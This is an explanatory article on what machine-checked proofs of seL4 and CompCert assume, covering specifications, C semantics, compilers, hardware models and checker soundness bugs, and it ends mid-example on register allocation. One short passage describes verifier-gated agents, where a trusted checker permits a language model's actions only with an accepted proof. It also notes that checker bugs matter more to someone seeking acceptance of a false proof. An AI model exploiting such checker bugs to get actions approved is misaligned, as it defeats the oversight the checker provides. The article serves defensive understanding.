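# What verified software assumes: seL4, CompCert and the bugs found outside their proofs

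## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise description requires. A proof is machine-checked when a computer has checked every step. The idea dates from the 1960s or earlier, but for decades it worked only on a small scale. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) lists software that has since been verified, including a compiler, a file system, a conference-management system and an operating-system kernel.

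seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system, which keeps the programs running on top of it apart and controls how they communicate. Its developers proved that their formal description predicts everything its C code, about 10,000 lines, does. CompCert is a compiler that translates C into processor instructions. Its author, Xavier Leroy, gave a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the source program, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) recounts.

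Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input to a program. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) points out that a program reading one megabyte of input has around 10^1,000,000 possible inputs, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and someone has to check by other means whether the model fits the real machine.

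### A small example

A 2009 handbook on writing requirements from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, works through the thermostat of an infant incubator. A nurse sets a lower and an upper temperature, and software reads a sensor and switches a heater. A bare version of the routine could look like this:

```
t = read_sensor();
if (t < low)        heater = ON;
else if (t > high)  heater = OFF;
```

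That is the implementation. The specification formally states what the routine should do. Suppose it has three clauses: below `low` the heater command must end up on, above `high` it must end up off, and anywhere else either command is allowed. A refinement proof shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. The specification may also allow behaviours the code never produces. Between the limits, the code always keeps the previous command, which is correct because the specification permits both.

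The proof is by cases, and the first attempt fails. Suppose the nurse has swapped the limits, so that `low` is 38 and `high` is 36, and the sensor reads 37. The heater must be on because the reading is below `low`, but it must also be off because the reading is above `high`. No code can satisfy both clauses. To complete the proof, the engineer has to add the premise that `low` is no greater than `high`. Without it, a proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, would have rejected the proof.

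The engineer now has a theorem about a sensor reading and a command to the heat source, but not about how warm the infant is. The FAA handbook lists that command, rather than air temperature, among the things the thermostat controls, because the thermostat affects air temperature only indirectly. To conclude that the infant will be warm, the engineer must also assume that the sensor reads about right and the heater heats. Below the C code, the engineer must assume that the compiler translates the routine faithfully and the processor executes it as the manual describes.

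The verified core is the part of a system whose behaviour the proof covers, here three lines of code. The assumption boundary separates what the proof establishes from what it assumes. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold in reality, including the specification, the tools and the hardware.

### The guarantee is a conditional

A machine-checked proof establishes that if the assumptions A1, A2, ..., An all hold, then the desired property P holds. It does not establish the assumptions themselves.

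If one of the assumptions turns out to be false, P may still be true. Say the engineer assumed that the compiler translates every program correctly, and then somebody finds that it mistranslates certain divisions. The heater routine contains no division, so it very likely still works. But the engineer now needs another reason to believe that it does, such as a weaker assumption that covers only the operations the routine uses.

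An attack can succeed against a verified system without refuting its proof, because the attack may break an assumption of the formal model. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) gives the example of row-hammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing to them. Formal models normally assume that only a write to a cell can change it, so row-hammer can compromise a verified system while the theorem remains true of the model. Murray and van Oorschot think outsiders seldom hear that the proof depends on such assumptions. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

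Other methods are conditional too. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, gives assurance only if the deployed program never reaches a state that the fuzzing missed. Murray and van Oorschot put the chance of meeting that condition at close to nil for any program of real size. A proof differs by leaving fewer places to doubt. Gerwin Klein, a leader of the seL4 project, claimed in 2009 that its proof takes 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, so an attacker or an evaluator has to look at what is left.

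### Adding up the doubt

The conditional form gives a limit on how likely P is to fail. Assume that the checker did its job, so that the "if ... then" is a real theorem. Then P can fail only if at least one of the A's fails. If the checker made an error, P might fail with every assumption intact. So whenever P fails, at least one of these things has happened: A1 failed, or A2 failed, and so on up to An, or the checker accepted a bad proof. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts every overlap more than once. Hence

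Pr(P fails) ≤ Pr(A1 fails) + ... + Pr(An fails) + Pr(checker error).

Adams and Levine stated the general rule for deductive logic in 1975. If a conclusion follows validly from its premises, the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

If a proof of property P rests on ten assumptions, each with a 0.1% chance of failing during a year of use, the chance that P fails that year is at most 1%, plus the chance of an error in the checker. This bound doesn't require the assumptions to fail independently. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 0.9955%. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 0.1%. The chance that P fails can be lower still, because P may still hold when an assumption fails.

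With many premises, the bound can be correct but useless. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Taken together, the premises that each ticket loses imply that every ticket loses, which is certainly false. The bound is also 100%, because it adds up 1,000 chances of 0.1%. With few premises, the largest chance of error matters most. If one of the ten assumptions has a 5% chance of being false and the others have 0.1% each, the bound is 5.9%, and making the other nine certain would only lower it to 5%.

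This arithmetic needs numbers that people rarely have. Murray and van Oorschot discuss attempts to estimate the probability that a piece of software will never fail, and they doubt that such estimates mean much without a large body of data to test them against. A heater element may have failure records, but there is no population of similar cases for estimating the chance that a processor's formal model leaves out something that matters. Attackers make estimation harder, since a memory fault that almost never happens by accident may happen on demand once somebody knows how to cause it. The bound is still useful for showing which terms exist and that a very small checker term does not shrink the others.

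### Five classes of assumption

Assumptions can be sorted by what would have to be wrong for them to fail.

| Class | What the proof takes as given | In the incubator |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formal statement captures what people want | The limits and the reading are both in Celsius |
| Model of the source language | The mathematical account of C matches C as compilers treat it | `t < low` means what the proof takes it to mean |
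| Tools | Compiler, linker and proof checker work correctly | The compiled routine does what the C text does |
| Model of the machine | Processor and memory behave as modelled | `heater` changes only when the routine writes to it |
| Environment | The surroundings and the people in them behave as expected | The sensor sits inside the incubator |

Specifications are harder to judge than they look. In an example from the FAA handbook, the first draft of a variable list doesn't specify whether temperatures are in Centigrade or Fahrenheit. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported needing about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem, and what it claimed about the system, well enough to lecture on it. The seL4 project cautions on its proofs page that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. Alastair Reid, who worked on Arm's processor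 specifications, concluded in his 2017 talk *How can you trust formally verified software?* that specifications are part of the trusted computing base and need testing like anything else in it.

The source language forms a separate class because C has no single agreed meaning to model. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give an example from the widely used compiler GCC. One stage treats a pointer, a value that holds a memory address, as carrying a record of where it came from, while a later stage treats the same pointer as a plain integer. These views are incompatible and permit different optimisations, so a proof based on either would misdescribe part of the compiler.

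Engineers can move an assumption from one class to another, for example by using a verified compiler. Sergey's 2018 lecture slides express compiler correctness as an equation: for every program and input, interpreting the C source gives the same result as executing the compiled code on an x86 processor. Once somebody has proved this equation, users don't need to trust the compiler, but they still need to trust the definitions of the C interpreter and x86 execution that the equation uses.

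Murray and van Oorschot instead classify assumptions by who controls them. They separate deployment conditions that an operator can enforce, the presumed abilities of an attacker, and facts about the domain that nobody in the project controls, such as hardware working to its specification. Their scheme is better for deciding who must act. For instance, seL4's proof that information does not leak between partitions requires the operator to disable the normal delivery of device interrupts, and the proof does not apply if the operator leaves it on. Classifying assumptions by which part is wrong is better for studying failures, because a bug report usually identifies the faulty part.

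### Assumptions nobody noticed

Some assumptions are written down because the proof cannot be completed without them. The premise that `low` is no greater than `high` was one. The seL4 proof works the same way at a larger scale. According to a reply in the seL4 forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the proof lists every entry point of the kernel, and it fails unless every function reachable from those entry points has either a proof or an explicit assumption.

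A prover cannot detect that the model leaves out part of the real system. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team completed a proof that seL4 can stop unwanted information flow between partitions. Their paper warned that if somebody ported the kernel to a chip with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them, programs could pass messages through those registers and the proof might still hold. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month of that being written, on the ARMv6 platform that the team had already verified. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when switching between programs. Because the kernel never used that state, the model did not contain it, and the prover could not detect the leak. The response included a further proof effort, over a detailed and tested model of the ARM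 instruction set, to look for other state of the same kind.

A wrong assumption can also be stated openly in a long definition and still be easy to miss. ARM's manual marks some results as UNKNOWN, meaning that they may change from moment to moment. A model that Khakpour and colleagues used for proofs about ARM processors represents every such result by one fixed constant. One can therefore prove in the model that an instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN value, which is not safe to assume of a real chip. To notice this, a reader has to go carefully through about 7,000 lines of definitions. Murray and van Oorschot think it does not undermine the isolation properties that Khakpour's group proved, which seems right. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the property being proved.

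The sum in the bound has no term for an assumption that nobody noticed. An analyst can add a catch-all entry, "the model omits nothing relevant", but the number assigned to it will be a guess about things the analyst has not thought of. Before Spectre was disclosed in January 2018, few engineers would have estimated the chance that a processor, guessing the result of a bounds check and running ahead, leaves traces of forbidden memory in its cache.

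### The small checker

The risk of a bug in the checker itself is usually thought to be small. Finding a proof can take years of work or very large programs, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows a rule. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes two ways to exploit this. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the system stores the complete low-level proof, and a sceptic can check it with a small independent program, even one the sceptic wrote. In the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised when memory was too scarce to store proofs, only a small kernel of code can create theorems, and only by applying the rules of logic. Bugs outside the kernel can't produce a false theorem, but the sceptic has to trust the kernel. Isabelle/HOL, in which the seL4 team did most of its proofs, belongs to the LCF family.

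Even a small kernel can contain bugs. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel within a week. A soundness bug lets the checker accept a false statement, from which anything can then be proved. Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). The later one was discovered after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate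 one in nanoda, according to the Lean release notice.

Paulson once wrote, in a thread with Matthias Schmalz on the Isabelle mailing list, that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* similarly advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions first. The Lean bugs do not change this for people who want their theorems to be true, but they matter more when someone only wants a proof accepted, because that person may look for inputs that honest users never hit.

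That situation is why people are interested in small checkers outside mathematics. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, presents a minimal checker for such proofs, so that the recipient need trust only the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect the same approach for AI-written software, with small non-AI kernels checking proofs that an AI produced. A verifier-gated agent applies the idea to actions. An untrusted part, such as a language model, proposes actions, and a trusted checker permits only those that come with an accepted proof of safety.

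When such an agent controls the incubator, it proposes to switch the heater on and supplies a proof that the specification allows this at the current reading. If the proof is invalid, the checker blocks the action, however clever the agent is. But if the sensor slips out through the incubator's port into a cool room, the reading stays below `low`. The agent's proofs are all valid, the checker accepts them, and the heater stays on.

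## The assumptions seL4 states

The seL4 team published its assumptions with its proof. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved the rest. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies individual processor instructions. About 1,200 lines of the C were boot code, leaving the 7,500 lines that Klein claimed for the proof. The boot code and assembly code together made up almost a fifth of the kernel.

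### From specification to C

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but leaves many choices open. For scheduling, it lets the kernel run any thread (a running program or part of one) that is ready, or sit idle. The executable specification settles those choices. In it, the kernel runs the ready thread with the highest priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. The developers wrote it as a prototype in the language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL. The third description is the C code, which they then wrote by hand for speed.

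Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C refines the executable one. Refinements chain, so the C also refines the abstract specification. Each proof uses a relation R that says when a state σ of the upper description matches a state s of the lower one. The team had to show, for every kind of step:

If R(σ, s) holds and the lower machine can step from s to s′, then the upper machine can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

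Repeating the argument covers runs of any length. The model lets user programs change anything they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes or loops forever inside a call, as long as the assumptions hold.

Most of the effort went into proving invariants, statements that are true before and after every kernel call. The team proved more than 150, including one that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. The whole proof took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2.

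### The current list

The seL4 project now lists seven assumptions. It also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly, but it leaves these two off the list because it considers them different in kind.

The first assumption is that about 340 lines of ARM assembly are correct, with a similar amount on other architectures. This code mainly handles kernel entry, kernel exit and direct access to hardware. If it restored one register wrongly on exit, a program would resume with a wrong value, even though every theorem about the C code would still be true. Some of the assembly is easy to check by reading it. For example, one function is a single instruction that reads a fault register, and the proof assumes only that it does not change memory.

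The hardware must work as the formal model specifies, without tampering, overheating, cosmic rays that flip bits or ordinary manufacturing quirks. Klein (2014) describes a development board that kept delivering interrupts, which are signals from devices, after the kernel had masked them. In the model a masked interrupt never arrives, so code that handles one is dead code, and a developer tidying the kernel would delete it. The team could have added the fault to the model and proved that the kernel raises an alarm, but only after someone had observed the fault on the board.

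Hardware management is a separate assumption. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in caches and recent address translations in a table called the TLB, and the kernel has to clear entries that have gone stale. If the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program but leaves the old translation in the TLB, the program can go on using the page. The proof assumes that the clearing operations work and don't affect the kernel's own behaviour. Klein and colleagues relied on ordinary testing for the cache and TLB operations.

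About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and set up its first state. The proof shows by induction that the kernel's invariants hold after every call if they hold before the first, and it relies on the boot code to establish them. If a boot routine created two overlapping kernel objects, the invariants would not hold at the start, and nothing proved about later calls would apply. The team had verified an earlier design of the boot code, but not its C implementation.

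Direct memory access, or DMA, lets a device such as a disk controller write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that DMA devices are absent or behave correctly. On the project's mailing list in 2015, Corey Richardson pointed out that a driver could apparently put any address into a disk controller's table and make the controller write disk contents over physical memory. Gerwin Klein confirmed that "seL4 does not enforce absence of DMA" and that whoever builds the system must validate the assumption. They can trust or verify the drivers, or use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which addresses a device can reach. An IOMMU makes the case for trust much simpler, as Klein noted, but the proofs do not cover it either. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes address translation for devices into account.

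### Virtual memory

The oddest item on the list concerns virtual memory, which gives each program its own set of addresses. The hardware translates these into physical addresses so that programs cannot access each other's data. The team fully verified how the kernel uses this mechanism to control user programs.

The kernel's own reads and writes also go through address translation, but the model of C treats memory as one flat array in which a value stays where the kernel put it. To justify this, the kernel keeps a fixed window onto physical memory in every address space, where each address always maps to the same physical location. The flat model is accurate if this window is always present and correct.

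The seL4 team wrote down the conditions that its virtual memory assumption depends on and proved that the kernel meets them. But people drew up that list, and the prover cannot detect a missing condition as it can in the rest of the proof, because the model has no address translation step at which the proof could fail. The seL4 project acknowledges this, saying "you have to trust us" that the list is complete and correct. It also notes that most verification projects would not list virtual memory as an assumption. That seems a fair point in its favour, and a shorter list of assumptions in another project may only mean that someone looked for them less closely.

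Klein (2014) reported that members of the group had modelled the kernel's memory accesses from first principles in separate work. The team left this out of the main proof to get the most from its resources.

### Storage channels and timing channels

The last assumption matters only for confidentiality, the theorem that programs do not obtain information they have no right to read. The theorem compares two runs of the system, because a single run cannot show whether information leaked. The runs start in states that match in everything visible to partition P. If the partition that is running may send information to P, the states must also match in everything visible to that partition. Everything else may differ. Each run then takes one step. If the resulting states still match in everything visible to P, no information reached P from the parts that differed.

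The state includes registers and memory, and P "cannot tell apart" two states if the parts visible to P are equal. A storage channel passes information through a stored value, so it makes the two states differ and the proof fails. The method can also detect leaks through some state that the model omits. If the kernel read an unmodelled register and passed the value to a program, the specification would contain an arbitrary choice visible to that program, which the theorem does not permit. The method can still miss leaks through state that the kernel never reads, as the ARMv6 leak showed.

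In a timing channel, one program fills the cache in a pattern that depends on a secret, and another measures how long its own memory accesses take. Two runs with different secrets may end in equal states and differ only in how long they took. As Klein (2014) notes, none of the formal models contain time, so the theorem can be true while the secret leaks. The seL4 project states that the assumption that the model captures every relevant channel is false, so the conclusion holds only for channels included in the model. Functional correctness and integrity, the property that programs cannot change data without permission, do not depend on this assumption.

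### Taking the compiler off the list

In 2009 seL4's proof assumed that the compiler and linker were correct, but for some architectures it no longer does. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) describes a four-stage check of the final machine code against the C. The check uses translation validation, which tests each output of an untrusted translator, so it doesn't require proving anything about GCC.

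1. A parser turns the C source into a formal object in Isabelle/HOL, the same object that the 2009 refinement proof uses. The tools then convert each function into a graph whose nodes are assignments, branches and calls. The team proved in Isabelle/HOL that the graph refines the original.
2. On the other side, a decompiler takes the binary and works out what each instruction does, using a detailed model of the ARM instruction set in another prover, HOL4. It combines the instructions into one mathematical function and proves that this function describes the machine code correctly.
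3. The tools convert that function into a graph in the same language. This conversion is automatic, and in 2013 it had no proof.
4. For each pair of graphs, the tools ask an SMT solver whether any input could make the results differ. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, or establishes that there are none. If there are none, the compiled function does what the C does.

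Sewell and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a function that returns `(i + j) / 2` for two unsigned integers. GCC compiles it to three instructions: add, shift right by one bit, and return. The decompiler extracts the function `(r1 + r0) >>> 1`, where r0 and r1 are the registers holding the inputs. The solver would then have to show that the two expressions are equal for every pair of 32-bit inputs, which they are. If both inputs are 2^31, the sum wraps around to zero and both expressions give zero, although the average is 2^31. Validation guarantees that the binary matches the C, so it doesn't detect errors in the C itself, such as this overflow.

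Loops need more work because a solver can only examine finitely many paths. If a loop runs at most four times, the solver can show a fifth visit is impossible, and the tools can treat the code as loop-free. For other loops, the tools search for a point in the C loop and a point in the binary loop that the two programs reach in step. They then prove by induction that the values at those points correspond on every visit.

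The tools called the Z3 solver first, with a limit of two seconds, and passed the problem to a second solver, SONOLAR, if Z3 failed. For GCC 4.5.1 at its first optimisation level, they proved 234 of 260 function pairs and could not process the other 26, but no proof attempt failed. Of those 26, 21 were hardware functions that the earlier proof had assumed correct, three were boot functions with nested loops, and two belonged to an optional message fast path that contained hardware operations. At the second level, the kernel's usual setting, they proved only 145 of 225, because GCC rearranges code more freely there. By 2014 the count at that level was 214 of 266. Compiling at the first level instead typically slowed system calls by 15–25%.

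The exercise found no compiler bugs, but it did find places where GCC's behaviour differed from the team's model of C. For example, GCC on ARM stored certain enumerated constants in the smallest type that fitted, while the parser treated them as 32-bit. The team changed the source to remove the ambiguity.

seL4's verification no longer depends on trusting the compiler. It depends instead on the validation tool having no bug that makes it miss a real mismatch in seL4, which Klein (2014) calls a second-order assumption. A compiler error can cause harm only if GCC mistranslates the kernel and the tool misses that mistake. The compiler therefore adds to the total doubt only the probability that both happen, which can't be greater than the probability of either. The tool's two solvers give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL because neither constructs theorems through a small kernel, as Isabelle/HOL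 does. The verification also assumes that the instruction-set model matches real chips and that the binary is loaded into memory correctly.

All this work was for 32-bit ARM. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it. On 64-bit ARM and on Intel processors, users still have to trust the compiler and the linker.

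### Why not a verified compiler?

The seL4 team tried compiling the kernel with CompCert, which is itself verified. Klein (2014) reports that CompCert version 1.10 could translate seL4 with only minor changes to the code. At first, the compiled kernel crashed. The fault was in the team's linker scripts, which tell the linker where to put things in memory and which neither proof covered. The scripts relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee, and the team fixed the problem easily.

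A harder problem was that the two proofs may interpret C differently. The seL4 proof shows that the source, under its own interpretation of C, does only what the specification allows. CompCert's theorem shows that the binary does only what the source allows under CompCert's interpretation. The two results can be combined only if both interpretations agree on seL4's code, or at least if CompCert's allows no behavior that seL4's forbids.

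The seL4 and CompCert models of C differ in places. Page-table code has to compute an address as a number and then use it as a pointer. The C standard effectively forbids this, so it is undefined behaviour, which has no meaning under the standard. The seL4 model permits it and gives it the meaning any kernel programmer would expect. As Klein (2014) understood it, CompCert's model requires strict conformance to the standard. CompCert would still translate the code as expected, but the conditions of its correctness theorem would not hold, so the theorem would not guarantee anything about the result. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2018), in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel*, describe seL4's reading of C as liberal, close to a portable assembler, and CompCert's as conservative.

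Comparing the two models of C formally would have been laborious, because CompCert's proof is in Coq, whose logic is not directly compatible with that of Isabelle/HOL. Translation validation avoids the comparison by starting from seL4's interpretation of C. If the binary matches the program as the seL4 team modelled it in its proofs, it doesn't matter whether GCC or the team has understood the C standard correctly. Klein (2014) thought the objection to CompCert would be weaker for an application that keeps to the standard.

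### Which seL4 is verified

The seL4 source code describes many possible kernels. Before compiling, a preprocessor includes or removes code according to the chosen processor, board and options, and the prover receives only the resulting code. For example, a check that reads `hw_irq > maxIRQ` in the source becomes `hw_irq > 187` for a particular board, and a proof about 187 does not carry over to a board with a different number. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) puts the number of possible kernels at about 1.1 trillion, or 2^40.

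A verified configuration is one such combination for which a proof exists. The combinations differ in how much the team has proved.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Both | Yes |
| 32-bit ARM with hypervisor support | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit ARM | Yes | Integrity done by 2025, confidentiality next | Not listed |
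| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, without the fast path | Both | Announced by Heiser in 2021 |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

Proofs for the variants with extra real-time features were still in progress, and the multicore kernel is not verified. No configuration's proof covers booting or the debugging interfaces. So a developer who builds the kernel with debugging on, or for two processor cores, gets one without a correctness proof. To get a verified kernel, the developer has to build from one of the configuration files the project supplies.

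Klein (2025) describes how the team is extending the proofs to more configurations. Where possible, the C code refers to a constant by name instead of by a number such as 187, so that one proof can cover every value with the required properties. Some options become ordinary `if` statements, which a proof can handle by considering both cases. In about a year, this work increased the number of ARM boards with verification support from three to all 23.

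Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that even the right configuration does not make a system secure. The kernel enforces whatever access policy it is given. If two components are supposed to be isolated but the setup gives each write access to the other's memory, the kernel will allow the writes. The seL4 team built a program that sets up access rights from a formal description, and by 2014 had proved that the program's design either produces the described state or halts. The proof did not yet cover the program's C code.

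### Are the assumptions limitations?

The seL4 project says its assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because an exhaustive list lets people examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is a good argument for listing the assumptions, but a less convincing one for denying that they are limitations. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 of "the limitations of our verification". They said these reflected a choice about resources, since other groups had already verified some assembly code and hardware interaction.

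Drivers on seL4 run as ordinary programs and control a device through its registers, which appear at memory addresses. The proof assumed that everything mapped into a program's address space behaved like memory, but device registers don't. CSIRO's *Introducing Device Untyped Memory in seL4* (2016) explains that the component that sets up drivers could mislabel device registers as ordinary memory and, in the worst case, crash the kernel. The verification was sound, but the system had violated a stated assumption. The team considered this more a matter of robustness than security, because only software that users already had to trust could cause it.

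The repair favours the project's side of the argument. Because the assumption was explicit, the engineers knew what to prove. They gave device memory its own type, added checks wherever the kernel might access it by mistake, and proved that kernel objects never overlap it. The kernel now avoids treating device registers as memory, whatever the setup component does. Before the repair, though, faulty setup code could have crashed a verified kernel, and a builder would reasonably have called that a problem. The seL4 project reports small defects over the years in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations.

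Some assumptions also require more work from users than others. A reviewer can read 340 lines of assembly in an afternoon or a week. The DMA assumption can require a system builder to verify a driver, which may be a separate project. The team already knows that the side-channel assumption is false, so anyone who needs to keep a secret from a program that can measure time has to find another defence.

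## What CompCert proves and which parts it leaves unproved

The seL4 team checked GCC's output for one program, whereas CompCert's developers used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to prove a compiler correct for every program it accepts. They wanted to prevent compiler bugs that silently turn a verified source program into a wrong executable. Such bugs are common, and CompCert's manual cites a 1995 report of faulty integer division in 12 of 20 commercial compilers.

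### The theorem

Let Beh(X) be the set of observable behaviours that a program X can have. For a source program S and a compiled program C, the theorem is:

If compile(S) = C and S has no undefined behaviour, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

If compilation succeeds, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. It may have fewer possible behaviors than the source, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, if `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", C allows `f() + g()` to print them in either order, and the compiled program will use one of those orders.

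The theorem covers only successful compilations. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so users need testing or experience to find out whether CompCert accepts their programs.

Undefined behaviour includes dividing an integer by zero and reading past the end of an array. The formal statement in CompCert's *Module Complements* gives only a weak guarantee for programs that do such things. Each behaviour of the assembly code either equals a behaviour of the source or "improves upon" one that goes wrong. If a program prints "start" and then divides by zero, the compiled program will print "start" and may then do anything. The C standard guarantees even less, because a single undefined operation makes the whole run undefined, as Monniaux (2023) notes in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler*.

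"Observable" covers input and output, accesses to volatile variables, and whether and how the program ends. A volatile variable is one the programmer has marked as connected to something outside the program, such as a device register. In the incubator routine, the call to `read_sensor` is observable. The write to `heater` is observable only if the programmer declared `heater` volatile. Otherwise it is an ordinary memory write, and a compiler that dropped it might not violate the theorem.

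Execution time and memory use are not observable, so the compiled routine could take ten times as long as the engineer expected, or run out of stack space, without contradicting the proof.

Let Σ be the set of behaviours an engineer considers acceptable. If every behaviour of S is in Σ, then so is every behaviour of C, because by the theorem Beh(C) is contained in Beh(S). A proof that the incubator's C source has only acceptable behaviours therefore also holds for the compiled code, as long as Σ concerns only observable behaviour.

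The developers split the proof into 15 parts, one for each pass of the compiler, and chained them together. As in the seL4 proof, each part uses a relation between matching states, here called M, which links the program before the pass to the program after it. In the simplest case they had to show:

If M(σ, σ′) holds and the program before the pass can step from σ to τ, then the program after the pass can step from σ′ to some τ′ for which M(τ, τ′) holds, and both steps produce the same observable events.

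The seL4 proof starts from the lower program's step instead. CompCert's developers could work in the easier direction because the assembly language in their model is deterministic. Given the same inputs, the compiled program has only one possible run, so proving that this run matches the source covers everything the program can do.

### One file through the compiler

The S and C in the theorem are data structures inside the compiler, not a text file and an executable. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the steps before S and after C to find where an error could still produce wrong code. The table follows the incubator routine, saved as `thermostat.c`, through those steps.

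| Stage | What happens to the file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program pastes in header files and replaces `ON` with 1 | Trusted |
| Lexing | The text becomes a list of words and symbols | Trusted |
| Pre-parsing | Names of types get a mark that separates them from other names | Trusted |
| Parsing | The list becomes a tree that shows which `else` belongs to which `if` | Proved |
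| Elaboration | The tree gets types and loses some constructs that later stages do not support | Trusted |
| Type-checking | A checker confirms that the types fit together | Proved |
| 15 compilation passes | The tree becomes a list of abstract assembly instructions | Proved, with register allocation checked afterwards |
| Expansion | Pseudo-instructions become sequences of real instructions | Trusted |
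| Printing | The instructions become text | Trusted |
| Assembling and linking | External programs turn the text into an executable and add libraries | Trusted, with an optional check afterwards |

The preprocessor has no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about it. The parser is proved correct against a formal grammar of C, but an unproved pre-parser must first determine which names refer to types. For example, `a * b;` declares `b` as a pointer if `a` is the name of a type, and otherwise multiplies `a` by `b`.

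Elaboration rewrites the program, for example by moving a static variable declared inside a function to the top level and renaming it if necessary. If elaboration confused two variables, the proved passes would faithfully compile the wrong program. A user can guard against this with the option `-dc`, which makes the compiler write out the elaborated program as C. CompCert's website suggests reading that version, or running verification tools on it instead of the original.

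At the other end, the proved passes produce some pseudo-instructions, such as "set up a stack frame" and "copy a block of 12 bytes". Unproved OCaml code expands each one into several real instructions. The proofs depend on a list, written in Coq, of the registers that each pseudo-instruction may overwrite. The OCaml code is in a different file, and the developers have to keep it consistent with the list by hand.

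The printer has one case for each kind of instruction. If a case produces invalid output, the assembler rejects it and the user sees an error, but the assembler accepts a valid instruction even if it is the wrong one. After linking, a user can run Valex, a tool from AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert. Valex compares the finished executable with the compiler's internal list of instructions, so it can catch errors by the assembler and linker.

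### From Coq to a running compiler

CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq's programming language. Coq's extractor removes the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml. An ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles the result together with some handwritten OCaml code. The trusted computing base therefore includes Coq's kernel, the extractor and OCaml.

Coq has had about one critical bug a year, according to a count that Monniaux and Boulmé quote. They doubt this matters much for CompCert, because its developers would have to hit such a bug by accident without noticing, and the resulting bad optimisation would have to pass every test. This is a good argument as long as nobody is trying to get a false proof accepted.

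The extractor is slightly more worrying in principle. Some Coq programs have types that OCaml cannot express, so the extractor inserts a command that turns off OCaml's type checks at those points. A mistake there could corrupt memory. CompCert may also be the only major project that relies on the extractor, so other users are unlikely to find its faults first. Even so, Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code.

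Coq can refer to a handwritten OCaml function through an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. Suppose an axiom restricts a constant to values below 10, but the developer links that constant to an OCaml value of 11. The extractor discards the condition, so any theorem that relied on it may not hold for the running program. CompCert avoids this by assuming only that these outside functions exist and have a certain type, not that their answers are right.

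### The register allocator

One of those outside functions is the register allocator. A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the storage slots on which it does arithmetic. The allocator decides which variable goes in which register and when to move one to the stack in memory. Good allocators use complicated heuristics that are hard to verify.

Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, left the allocator unproved and verified a checker for its results. Take a function with parameters `a` and `b`, shown here with one possible allocation:

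```
s = a + b          r2 = r0 + r1
d = a - b          r1 = r0 - r1
p = s * d          r0 = r2 * r1
return p           return
```

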